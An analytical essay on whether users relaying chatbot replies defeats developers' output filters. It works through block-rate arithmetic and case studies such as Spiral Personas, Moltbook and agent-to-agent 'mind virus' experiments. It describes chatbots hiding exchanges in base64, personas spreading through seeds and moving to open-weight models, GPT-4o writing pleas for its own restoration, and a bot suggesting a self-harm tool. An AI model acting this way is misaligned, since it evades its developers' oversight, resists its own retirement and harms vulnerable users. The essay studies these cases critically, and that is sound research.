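**Correlation.** In the second row, the filter's misses are no longer typical. Without the filter, the 990,000 replies that it would block produce 495,000 exposures, and the 10,000 that it misses produce another 50,000. The filter therefore stops 99% of replies but only 91% of exposures.

If the replies a 99% filter misses are *k* times as likely to be passed on as the blocked ones would have been, the filter divides exposures by 1 + 99/*k*. When *k* is 10, it divides them by 10.9, and when *k* is 99, it only halves them. When *k* is one half, it divides them by 199, which is better than the factor of 100 its block rate suggests.

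*k* could be above or below 1. Crude and shocking replies are the easiest for a classifier to recognise, and users like to post screenshots of them, which would push *k* below 1. But someone who wants a text to sign and send prefers one that sounds reasonable, and a filter tends to let such text through. So *k* is probably low for screenshots shared for a laugh and high for text that people pass off as their own. Developers' block rates can't settle this, because they count replies or attempts, not what users did next.

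**Substitution.** In the third row, the filter still blocks 990,000 replies, but users get 198,000 of them from another model and relay those as often as any others. That adds 99,000 exposures to the 5,000 from replies the filter misses. Raising the block rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts exposures from 5,000 to 500 in the first row, but only from 104,000 to about 100,400 here. A developer would prevent more exposures by persuading other developers to adopt similar filters than by improving its own.

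In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers got the model to write code showing how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to older and weaker models and reported that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Blocking that reply in Fable 5 therefore did little to keep people from getting the code. Anthropic now proposes to score the severity of a jailbreak partly by how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. OpenAI reasons similarly when it lets its models translate or summarise restricted material that a user has pasted in, because the user already has it.

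How much of the blocked material users can replace depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", and for those a block at the source is close to final. An angry post about a politician is very easy to replace, since dozens of models and most people can write one.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Those reports suggest that the wider effort was already under way and did not depend on ChatGPT for its plans, so the refusal probably had a limited effect.

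Substitution also requires a user who wants the text. The operator in that case knew what to look for and had a reason to try elsewhere. When a filter blocks dangerous advice about a rash, the person who asked does not seek it from another company, because they never knew it existed. Filtering therefore works best on harmful replies that nobody asked for and worst on propaganda, where the person asking also intends to relay it.

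Developers can ban such users' accounts as well as filter replies. In June 2026 OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely run from China, that had used its models in influence work on American debates about AI, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including some influence operations, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These cases show that some unwanted replies got through, but also that control at the source has an advantage that a single block rate doesn't measure. When a developer later finds a miss, it can act to reduce the number of unwanted replies in the next period, and perhaps the share that the filter lets through.

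### When one miss has most of the readers

The formula uses the average number of readers, which can mislead when a few posts get most of the attention. Suppose that in the unfiltered case, 999 of the 1,000 relayed replies reach 100 people each and the last one reaches 400,100. The total is still 500,000 readers, and the average is still 500.

A 99% filter now leaves about ten relayed replies, as before, and has a 1% chance of missing the big one. About 1,000 people read something unwanted if it catches the big one, and about 401,000 do if it misses. The expected number is still 5,000, but neither outcome is close to that. A developer that watched its filter for a few periods would probably see about 1,000 exposures in each and conclude that the filter was working better than it had hoped. Over 100 such periods, the chance of at least one big miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

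The filter is still useful, because without it there would have been a big post in every period. But the average doesn't show that the remaining risk is a small chance of something large. Truth Terminal posted for almost four months before one short endorsement helped push a coin's value to $300 million.

After the 2024 US election, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not seen any election-related influence operation draw viral engagement or build a lasting audience by using its models. That is evidence that most such campaigns reach few people, but it is much weaker evidence that the filter works, because most propaganda fails to find an audience whether or not anyone blocks it, and because OpenAI was looking for organised operations, not ordinary users who post a striking reply. If readership is as uneven as in the example, a developer should also expect a long run without a viral case before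 its first one.

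## The view that relaying puts messages beyond a filter's reach

Calculations about filtering start from the number of unwanted replies. People who think relaying defeats filters object to this starting point because, they argue, much of the harm comes from replies that no sensible developer would block, so even a perfect filter would not prevent it.

The argument has four steps. First, a reply that is harmless to the person who asked for it can still hurt someone else who reads it, or do damage only when there are thousands like it. Second, the person who relays it supplies what a chatbot lacks, such as an account in good standing, a reputation and the legal capacity to own property or complain as a customer. Third, copies keep circulating after someone corrects the original. Fourth, if a developer stops its model from playing some *persona* (a stable character that a model maintains across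 one or more conversations), people can move that persona to an open-weight model. Pamphlets and chain letters had some of these properties too, so each step needs checking for what AI adds.

### Replies that no filter would block

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a short, friendly message asking an old friend for her new address. If she moved to get away from him, the message will frighten her, but its wording is the same whatever her reason for moving. To distinguish these cases, the filter would need information about why she moved, which the man has no reason to mention and she has no way to provide.

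The number of messages is a separate problem, as with ChatGPT's referrals to 404 Media. Suppose one in 500 people who ask for a polite letter to a journalist belongs to an organised campaign. A filter that blocked such letters would refuse 499 other people for every campaigner it stopped.

Both problems are older than AI, since lobby groups have long handed out template letters for supporters to sign. A chatbot makes the letters harder to recognise because it words each one differently, and it can lead many people to send them without anyone organising it. But its developer has a record of every letter, which the author of a template never had. This step is therefore weaker against a developer that looks for patterns across accounts than against a filter. Such a search helps most when a few accounts make many requests, and less when thousands of unconnected customers get similar replies,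 because then the developer has nobody to ban.

### Lopez's search of Reddit

The most detailed record of a case like that is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) by Adele Lopez, a software engineer. She wanted to know what chatbots were getting their delusional users to do. She went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and looked at a few other websites. She didn't use AI to find or record cases because a model might sabotage the work.

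Lopez concluded that psychosis was the exception in a larger pattern, in which chatbots took on personas that claimed to be conscious and wrote constantly about spirals and recursion, and users posted on their behalf. She called these characters Spiral Personas and their quasi-religious ideas Spiralism. She traced almost all of them to ChatGPT, probably to its GPT-4o model. One of the few others came from a man who seems to have used only the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

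She describes a typical sequence, with the warning that its order and timing vary a good deal:

- **Awakening.** A user with an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes a long-dormant one, reports that their AI has "awakened". In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a *seed*, a prompt that people share online so that other chatbots take on a similar persona.
- **The pair.** The user introduces the persona on several forums, usually with a few lines of their own and then a long manifesto by the chatbot. The account's earlier interests fade. The two sign posts jointly, and users call the partnership a "dyad".
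- **The project.** The pair starts something larger, such as a forum, a website or a set of new seeds.

In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, Lopez estimates that about 30% of cases reached a project. Some users saved files, which Lopez calls spores, describing their AI's persona so that it could reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Others published treatises on consciousness, many openly meant as training data for future models. Many campaigned for AI rights, and one "AI Bill of Rights" on Reddit listed rights to existence, memory and refusal.

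In some cases the user eventually only copied text between two chatbots. "We are being used as copy and paste bots", one user joked. In one such exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a standard way of encoding text, and the people doing the pasting presumably could no longer read it. Lopez decoded the messages, which began with rules of non-violence and later set out a schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium posts a week. New recruits were to paste a seed into several AI systems and report what happened. It is unclear whether anyone kept to the schedule.

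A filter would have had little reason to stop most of this material, since a poem about spirals or a petition for AI rights breaks no rule. But the private conversations behind such posts could be much worse for the user who had them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something suppressed. A classifier that reads whole conversations could plausibly flag that exchange, so Spiral Personas are only partly an example of harmless-looking replies.

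### What 115 cases can show

Lopez searched for accounts that posted on behalf of AIs, so she could find only users who had relayed something. Her cases show what such posts look like but not how often a chatbot leads its user to post. In the comments under her study, she put the number of recorded cases at 115, some of them not delusional, and guessed, without much confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all. Based on her figure of about 800 million ChatGPT users, that is between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000. A reader replied that most people write little or nothing online, so the number with such a persona could be far higher if having one doesn't make them post more.

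She alone decided what counted as a case. When another reader challenged her claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, she agreed she might have overstated it and revised the text. The study is good evidence that the pattern exists, but weak evidence of how common or harmful it is.

Lopez also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, which users in these forums disliked for being less "emergent". She writes that about half the time they produced a persona with "the right sort of vibe". This suggests that the personas could still appear after users were moved to a newer model. But she judged the results by feel and did not compare the seeds with ordinary mystical prompts. She also thinks that nearly any model will produce a Spiral Persona for someone who is trying to get one. If so, a seed may add little to what a user could ask for in plain words.

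Her figures allow a rough check on whether seeds alone could have sustained the phenomenon. If seeds work half the time, 30% of the resulting pairs start a project, and every project spreads seeds, then each person who spreads seeds must get 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3), or about seven, others to try one to produce one new spreader. If seeds always worked on GPT-4o, the number would be between three and four. That would be hard to reach in the small forums Lopez describes, which had around ten subscribers and where posts got one upvote or none, although users also posted elsewhere. More likely, GPT-4o produced most of the personas afresh, and CivAI reports that they usually appeared spontaneously. Relaying would then have spread the posts, while the personas kept coming from a model that OpenAI controlled.

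### What the relayer lends

Users gave the personas accounts to post from, but these attracted few readers. According to Lopez, moderators of ordinary forums removed the posts fairly quickly, which was often why users set up their own forums.

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned to get it back, and OpenAI restored it within days. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" wrote that many of the messages he received asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o". The model could not have sent those messages itself, and OpenAI would have had little reason to listen if it had. Users could send them, but their standing as paying customers mattered more because it gave OpenAI a reason to listen.

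No acceptable filter would have stopped those messages. To block them, OpenAI would have had to forbid ChatGPT from helping customers complain about the company, which would have been a worse abuse than anything in the letters.

Ghostwriters and press agents have always relied on someone else's name, and readers of a ghostwritten letter know no more about who wrote it than readers of a pasted one. The GPT-4o case was unusual because the model wrote arguments for keeping itself in service. It need not have planned anything, because a user who is upset at losing a chatbot and asks it for help with a protest letter will get one.

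### Friends, parasites or foes

Lopez gives three readings of the personas and thinks more than one may be true. The first is that they are what they appear to be, something like friends. They ask for company, rights and some continuity from one chat to the next, and they call the lack of continuity "the ache". Lopez does not rule out that real feelings cause them to say this.

On another reading, the personas are parasites, a word she reserves for those that harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and that also lead to more such personas. The parasitism could be accidental, if a model happened on a style of text that people like to copy, or it could be deliberate. Her evidence that it is deliberate is that users with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. Some were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts.

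The most pessimistic reading is that they are hostile and making a clumsy first attempt at takeover. A model that knew it was too weak to succeed might gather followers, practise secret communication and leave its plans where a stronger successor would learn them in training.

Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is accidental parasitism, carried on by humanlike personas that mostly mean no harm. The evidence supports her view that it is accidental. Nearly all these users were talking to the same model, which is enough to explain why they got the same themes. Base64 is also a poor way to hide messages, since anyone can decode it in seconds, and Lopez calls the takeover documents very silly.

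There is also little sign of coordination. Lopez found that most users were absorbed in their own AI and rarely posted about anyone else's, although The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes *Rolling Stone* on believers "working in tandem" to spread their ideas. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, she also rejected the word "cult" because the AI systems were not acting together and people were organising themselves around the systems. One critic of her study goes further and argues that users' beliefs about the texts explain the spread without any parasite.

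### What the parasite comparison predicts

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) takes the comparison literally and asks what parasitologists would expect. It differs from Lopez on what is being copied. It argues that a pattern of information, which can exist in both models and people, reproduces itself, and that the persona is a symptom of this pattern. A persona could therefore be kind, even sincerely, while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm its users.

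In biology, the way a parasite travels affects how much harm it can do to its host and still spread. The essay applies this to four routes:

| Route | Harm to the user that the route allows |
|---|---|
| A long private relationship with one user | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| Posts that reach new users | Higher, because the user only has to be well enough to post |
| Text that ends up in training data | Highest, because the user's part is over once the text is online |
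| Messages between AIs | Nothing holds it down once people play no part in the copying |

It then makes four predictions. Distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to one route. Features that help a persona spread, such as seeds and pleas for continuity, should last, while decorations such as spirals drift. If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones should emerge within months. Harm should split between very mild cases and severe ones, with fewer in between.

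The third prediction matters most for filters. A filter that blocks recognisable Spiral text leaves the less recognisable variants to spread. Over time, the variants it misses would become the ones people pass on most, and its block rate would make it seem more effective than it was.

The essay also says it would count against the comparison if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026 or if personas mixed several routes. Lopez had already reported such mixing in 2025, noting that projects often combined several forms. About half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting Spiral material by March 2026, which leaves fewer variants for selection to act on. According to the essay, strains may take longer to appear if the phenomenon stays small, but the comparison would then be of little use for prediction. On the evidence so far, the comparison with parasitology is a good description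 of the routes but has not yet led to any successful forecasts.

A commenter objects that copies of a model's files contain no random errors for natural selection to act on, and that training determines how models behave. That is true of models, but the essay is about texts, which people alter and choose between. A better objection is that a model can improve a message on purpose, without selection. The essay's author still expects selection to account for much of the improvement, as it did when people developed good ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked.

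### How well a persona survives copying

Personas can escape a developer's control only if they survive the move from one model to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents, models that use tools and act with little supervision. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. In another, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the conversation except what they had saved in files. An agent with a contaminated file then met a fresh one, for up to ten meetings in a row. The researchers had another model rewrite the messages over many rounds and kept those that spread best.

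Ideas often changed as they spread. After several meetings, a message about AI's dependence on American technology had become one about dependence on Linux and a type of processor, but it still spread just as well. The messages that kept their content usually included an instruction to copy the text word for word, as chain letters do. People who paste a seed copy it exactly without being told to, so they may preserve a persona better than agents that retell it.

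Where the agent saved the text also mattered. Among messages that told agents to carry out some action, such as saving an advertisement for a coin, those stored in an agent's standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those stored in other files. A user who pastes a persona file into a chatbot's custom instructions is probably putting it in the more effective place.

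However, defence was fairly easy. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had developed to overcome the warning. On a simulated social network, their method produced no successful messages, partly because the agents trusted posts less and partly because other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found nothing that spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) suggests that people sustained much of that network's strangest material. After a security breach, operators had to reconnect their agents, and anti-human content became about one-seventh as common.

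*Mind Viruses* also helps explain why strangers on Reddit ended up with the same imagery. The evolved messages were full of talk about resonance, nodes, consciousness and persistence, much like the Spiral posts. Messages that had not gone through selection contained most of these themes about as often. Models seem to already associate such language with spreading ideas, so two users could get similar manifestos without either copying the other. Messages stripped of these themes did spread somewhat less well on average.

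No people relayed messages between these agents, so the results apply most directly to a user who pastes a seed into another chatbot. In that case, they are evidence against the view that relaying escapes control. A seed does nothing until it enters a model, and a company that runs that model can warn it, train it or filter its replies. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) also found that commercial models resist this kind of influence. When a model took over a conversation that another model had begun, its replies shifted towards the other's, but most of the shift faded within one or two turns. On a log-odds scale, two closed models shifted by 3.98 and 0.21, while models that the researchers ran themselves shifted by between 6.8 and 12.9.

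### Copies, corrections and open-weight models

One Reddit user in CivAI's account posted an apology for everything he had published about his AI, saying none of his claims were accurate. The correction was generous, but it could reach only people who came back to his posts. Anyone who had already copied one would not see it. Newspapers have the same problem with corrections, and AI makes it only slightly worse.

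A newer kind of copy can produce more text, which a pamphlet cannot. A seed or a leaked set of instructions can get a model to write new messages in the same character. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023 had the codename Sydney, and its instructions leaked. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) used those instructions to get 12 models to write as Sydney, as part of a collection of 4,536 fables for comparing personas.

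Relayed text can also reach future models through their training data, as many Spiral manifestos were meant to. Developers choose that data, and Lopez recommends that they leave Spiralism out of it. But they can exclude only text they recognise, and only from their own models' training data.

The argument is strongest, in principle, for open-weight models. Lopez expected suppressed personas to "live on" through them, although she had seen nobody use Llama for this and suspected that it was too weak. *persona self replication experiment* (2026) tested this with an "awakened" persona from Reddit. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o until it favoured the persona. That model, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then specified what a successor should preserve, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o and a Llama model on the resulting conversations.

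They measured how much higher each model rated the awakened identity than six alternatives, on a scale from −2 to +2 and with no prompt describing the persona. Fresh GPT-4o's score rose 2.46 points, from −1.08 to +1.38, while Llama's rose only 0.17, from +0.25 to +0.42.

A second test looks better for the move to Llama. The original persona saw pairs of replies, one from itself and one from a copy, and had to pick its own. When both had the persona's prompt, it picked correctly in 26 of 50 pairs against Llama, about the same as guessing. The post concludes that the persona can move to a different model, but the prompt probably explains most of this result. Without the prompt, the original recognised its own reply in 49 of 50 pairs even against the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Against an ordinary GPT-4o that had only the prompt, it picked the wrong reply in 39 of 50 pairs. The test did not include an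 ordinary Llama with the same prompt, so it cannot show what fine-tuning added to Llama.

These results are in some tension with the post's remark that pasting a conversation into a different model carries a persona poorly. A well-written prompt seems able to reproduce a persona's manner while the prompt stays in place. Making a model inclined towards the persona without such a prompt takes fine-tuning, and in this attempt, fine-tuning Llama did little to create that inclination.

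The post also explains why OpenAI could suppress the personas of 2025. OpenAI controlled GPT-4o's files and the computers it ran on, it was willing to train against the personas, and other developers did not offer them a refuge. The first condition fails for any open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A user would still need the skill to run and fine-tune the model. Few of the people attached to a Spiral Persona seem to have had that skill. Ayrey, who built Truth Terminal on Llama, had it.

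## The view that the people who relay are both cause and check

Ayrey had the skill to run Truth Terminal on his own machine, but he also needed a reason to do it. A third view holds that control lies in people's choices of this kind. A chatbot's reply stays in the chat unless somebody has a reason to take it elsewhere, and usually nobody does. People pass replies on because they are amused, indignant, hopeful or paid, and on this view those reasons explain what spreads better than anything about the model does. People are also the main check on spread, because they pass on so little. If users relay one reply in 1,000, the other 99.9% go no further, whether good or bad.

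### GOAT as a story about crypto

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, made a similar argument in October 2024, while the story of an AI that had made itself rich was still spreading. Some readers took GOAT as an early sign of a long-expected danger, that a model would charm people into giving it resources. Newman answered that the episode showed a lot about crypto culture and very little about AI. A stranger had issued the coin, and its market value was mostly fictional. People in one corner of the crypto world found the bot funny and gave it money for fun.

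He added that startling stories about AI usually turn out to be less impressive when someone looks into them. The AI may have played a minor part or had help behind the scenes. The result may be a fluke that nobody can repeat, a success that depended on novelty, or a hoax. Newman was most suspicious of stories in which a person had "got" an AI to do something amazing. He accepted that AIs would some day make money online by themselves, but thought these early cases were more of a distraction than a useful preview.

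The success of the Moo Deng coin supports his view. But the crash after Truth Terminal's typo suggests that people bought partly because they believed an AI wrote the posts, so "very little about AI" is a slight overstatement. That belief made the model's words valuable, and an output filter can't change it.

### Believers and hosts

In the comments under Lopez's study, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, asked what people who posted for Spiral Personas expected from doing so. Few can have expected to make money. Lopez had described the texts closely but written little about what users believed or felt when they posted them. Someone who thinks that a conscious being is in trouble, and that spreading its words will help, has an obvious reason to spread them. Nostalgebraist thought this was probably misguided altruism, and that "parasite" was the wrong word,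 partly because hosts don't usually take on parasites voluntarily.

Nostalgebraist then imagined a description of Christianity that never mentions what Christians believe. In this description, Christianity is an unusual kind of text that infects people, who then adopt its vocabulary, try to infect others, and put up large buildings where they gather to hear the text read aloud. The description is accurate but omits that Christians do all this because they think the text makes true and very important claims. Nostalgebraist also found Spiral texts extremely boring as fiction or poetry, and doubted that anyone would spread them for their style.

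Another commenter preferred the account without beliefs, and argued that the texts that spread best will claim that AIs are conscious and deserve rights, whether or not the claim is true. Nostalgebraist replied that this prediction already depends on psychology, because it assumes that people tend to believe such claims and act on them. Without such an assumption, nobody can predict which texts a person will pass on out of the hundreds they see.

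Lopez agreed that users acted mostly out of altruism and curiosity, and that some of the pairs were just odd but harmless friendships. But she thought a parasite could have a willing host. An ant infected with cordyceps, a fungus that steers its host's behaviour, might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She also thought many users were acting on an inflated sense of their own importance that the AI had created and then reinforced. Two readers doubted that the AI had created it, and suggested that these users had already thought of themselves as overlooked geniuses.

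Everyone in this exchange can accept that belief leads to posting, but they disagree about where the belief comes from, and the evidence is mixed. Users who began by pasting in a seed had presumably gone looking for something, so they may have caused what followed. But the user whom a chatbot persuaded to disregard evidence that it was not sentient would be a poor check on what it wrote next, because checking it would require the judgement that the chatbot had just weakened.

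### How much people publish

Counts of shared conversations give a rough idea of how much people don't pass on. Search engines have found many of the links users create to share conversations, and 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes one researcher's collection. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. Even if every conversation in the collection came from a different person, it would represent only about one user in 7,000.

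Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so its larger number of indexed chats is probably due to how the two companies set up their links.

Counts of shared links can mislead in both directions. They include many conversations that were never meant for the public, since a user typically makes a link to send to one person or a small group, as Fortune (2026) explains in a report on Claude chats that appeared in Google results. They also leave out everything that people pasted into a message or captured as an image. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) recovered 507,714 interactions with ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

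*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from public links on five chatbots, most of them from ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' turns, compared with 5.18% in WildChat, a set of logs from people who let researchers keep their conversations in exchange for free access. The rate may be lower in ShareChat because users hold back the worst material, which would make them a useful check. But free access may also have attracted more people who wanted such material to WildChat, and developers can disable shared links to content that breaks their rules.

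### Demand, attention and supply

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that many commentators had exaggerated the risk of generative AI flooding the internet with convincing falsehoods, because demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. A larger supply matters only if people want more falsehoods than they can already find. Misleading stories were free and plentiful, yet the average internet user read very few. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, did most of the reading.

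People's attention is also limited, so new falsehoods compete with old ones for the same readers. False stories were already easy to write, and generative AI does not help with the harder part, getting them in front of people. AI might make falsehoods more appealing, but it can do the same for reliable news, which people see far more of. *Misinformation reloaded?* estimates that the gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misleading content than for reliable content for the net effect to favour misinformation.

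That last test is too strict. Suppose two of every 100 items that a person reads are misleading, and AI raises the number to four. Reliable items still outnumber misleading ones by 24 to one, but the person now reads twice as many misleading items as before.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument takes demand as given. *Misinformation reloaded?* sets aside the errors that chatbots make when well-meaning people use them, because it sees no clear way for these to spread and do serious harm. It also sets aside chatbots that befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, which it calls entirely speculative. Since then, ChatGPT has sent a stream of locked-out Instagram users to 404 Media, and Spiral Personas have come fairly close to the chatbot that befriends and misleads. Both cases were small and hardly refute a claim about society as a whole, but in both the chatbot helped create the wish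 to pass something on. Simon, Altay and Mercier also warn that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies.

Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, later reached the same conclusion about elections. Newer research on which posts spread fits that conclusion less well. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from 2023 to early 2025. Each carried a correction from Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate corrections. About 7% of the posts contained AI-generated material. These posts came from smaller accounts and were more often entertaining, and a model scored them as less believable and less harmful than the rest. They were still significantly more likely to go viral.

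*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found a similar pattern. It counted a misleading post as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month and medium. The share of AI-generated images was 1.56 times as high among viral image posts as among all the image posts, and the share of AI-generated videos was 1.25 times as high among viral videos as among all the videos. Real pictures with false captions were slightly under-represented among viral posts.

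These results are compatible with a fixed supply of attention, since AI posts may take readers from other misleading posts without adding to the total. They also show that small accounts can reach many people with AI material, which counts somewhat against the claim that reach is the bottleneck. Still, a factor of 1.56 means that only about one and a half AI images in 100 reached the top 1%. The studies provide little evidence about chatbots' replies. Both cover mostly images and video, and X users had already noticed and corrected every post in the 2025 sample.

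Grok provides better evidence about text because it answers publicly on X when users tag it. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads in which Grok took part. Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's replies in the same thread. They conclude that people treat Grok as a utility rather than a peer.

But reposts and quotes measure relaying better than likes do, and on those Grok does about as well as people:

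| Average per reply | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |

These averages don't adjust for how popular each thread was. Without that adjustment, they suggest that X users reply to Grok less than to each other but pass its words on about as often.

Most posts get little attention whoever writes them. *Cross-Platform Social Dynamics* (2023) looked at roughly 3 million posts and articles about ChatGPT from the three months around its launch and found that, on every platform, a small number of them received most of the interactions.

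### Comment Robert and its victims

The Chinese social network Weibo runs a chatbot called Comment Robert, which comments uninvited on randomly selected posts. Some comments are kind, some funny and some harsh. By June 2025 the bot had more than 1.7 million followers. Users who had received its comments formed a "Robert Victims Alliance" of more than 390,000 members to trade screenshots.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, collected about 4,100 submissions that the alliance's account published over 11 months of 2024. The account published about 12 a day, and the total came to one for every 95 members, so nearly everyone came to read rather than contribute.

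Readers made a second selection once the submissions were public. Most submissions concerned relationships, daily life, and studies or careers, but exchanges about social controversies, sensitive subjects and sex got the most likes, reposts and comments. Chen and colleagues think that Robert's blunt or overly literal replies to serious posts made people curious or uncomfortable, which got them talking. They also warn that people who submit screenshots probably favour extreme, funny or emotional exchanges. That bias makes it harder to tell what Robert usually writes, but it is what one would expect if people relay things for their own reasons.

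The collection also shows how people can catch what software misses. An automated tool gave Robert's comments low average scores for toxicity and insult, but when the researchers read a sample, they found comments that were much worse than their scores. When one user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades, an early version of Robert cheerfully suggested another tool for self-harm. Relaying exposed more people to such comments, but it also made the comments easier for outsiders to find. The researchers recommend that platforms use communities like this one as a source of reports.

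People can therefore pass on a message without endorsing it. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* lists satire, commentary and denying engagement (posting a picture of something so that the original gets no extra traffic) among people's motives. A count of relayed replies includes those shared for these reasons, so it overstates how many people a chatbot has persuaded.

### Moltbook

People can also spread messages attributed to AI that no AI wrote. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and officially allowed people only to watch. Within days, social media was full of screenshots of agents discussing their consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and asking for channels that people couldn't read. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

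One researcher checked the most viral screenshots about private communication and found that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments. No filter on any model could have stopped a post that a person typed or invented.

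Other posts did come from models, but people influenced them too. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. An owner sets an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in a set of text files, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), although some owners give their agents far more freedom than others.

The blogger Scott Alexander searched Twitter for the prompts that owners had used and found only a handful, including "go viral" and "post something provocative". He cautions in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) that owners with more specific prompts may have kept quiet about them. He also found that the agent campaigning hardest for encrypted messaging favoured an app that its user had built.

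*The Moltbook Illusion* tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. Moltbook agents normally wake up at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting may mean that a person is intervening. The study divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. It classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of six viral themes, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

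The timing evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the study. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap around the shutdown. Over 20 gaps, including that one, it would score about 1.5, and the study would class it as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the long gap.

The study also gives two conflicting accounts of which agents returned first when Moltbook came back: those with irregular timing, because their owners were there to reconnect them, or scheduled ones, because they needed no reconnecting. The phrase "my human" became almost four times rarer after the restart, even though Moltbook's own instructions had suggested it to agents, so a theme's decline is not good evidence that people had been prompting it. The traced screenshots are better evidence that people were behind what spread,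 though they cover only three posts.

Hardly anything on Moltbook caught on among the agents. More than 93% of comments got no reply. Alexander found that most projects were abandoned within three days, usually with no supporters except the agent that announced them, and he suspected that the few lasting ones had human guidance or a fixed prompt. Upvotes were extremely unequal, partly because of cheating. An agent called Shellraiser received 316,416 votes, which Alexander attributed to an exploit by its owner, and a memecoin in its name soon had a listed value of $4.35 million.

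Dhruv Batra worked on a 2017 Facebook experiment in which negotiating chatbots drifted into a shorthand. Newspapers reported that the company had shut them down because it feared a secret language. He told Kahn that Moltbook felt like a repeat of that episode, with people eager to see intention in things that have ordinary explanations. In 2026, app marketers were among those who catered to that eagerness.

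### What people pick

The main objection to relying on people as a check is that they pass on what is striking, and striking replies need not be true or safe. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 are startling. Among the startling replies 20% are false, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones. Users pass on one startling reply in 20, but only one ordinary reply in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the selection works:

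| | Replies | False replies | Passed on | False and passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 1,980 | 99 | about 2 |
| Startling | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,180 | 149 | about 12 |

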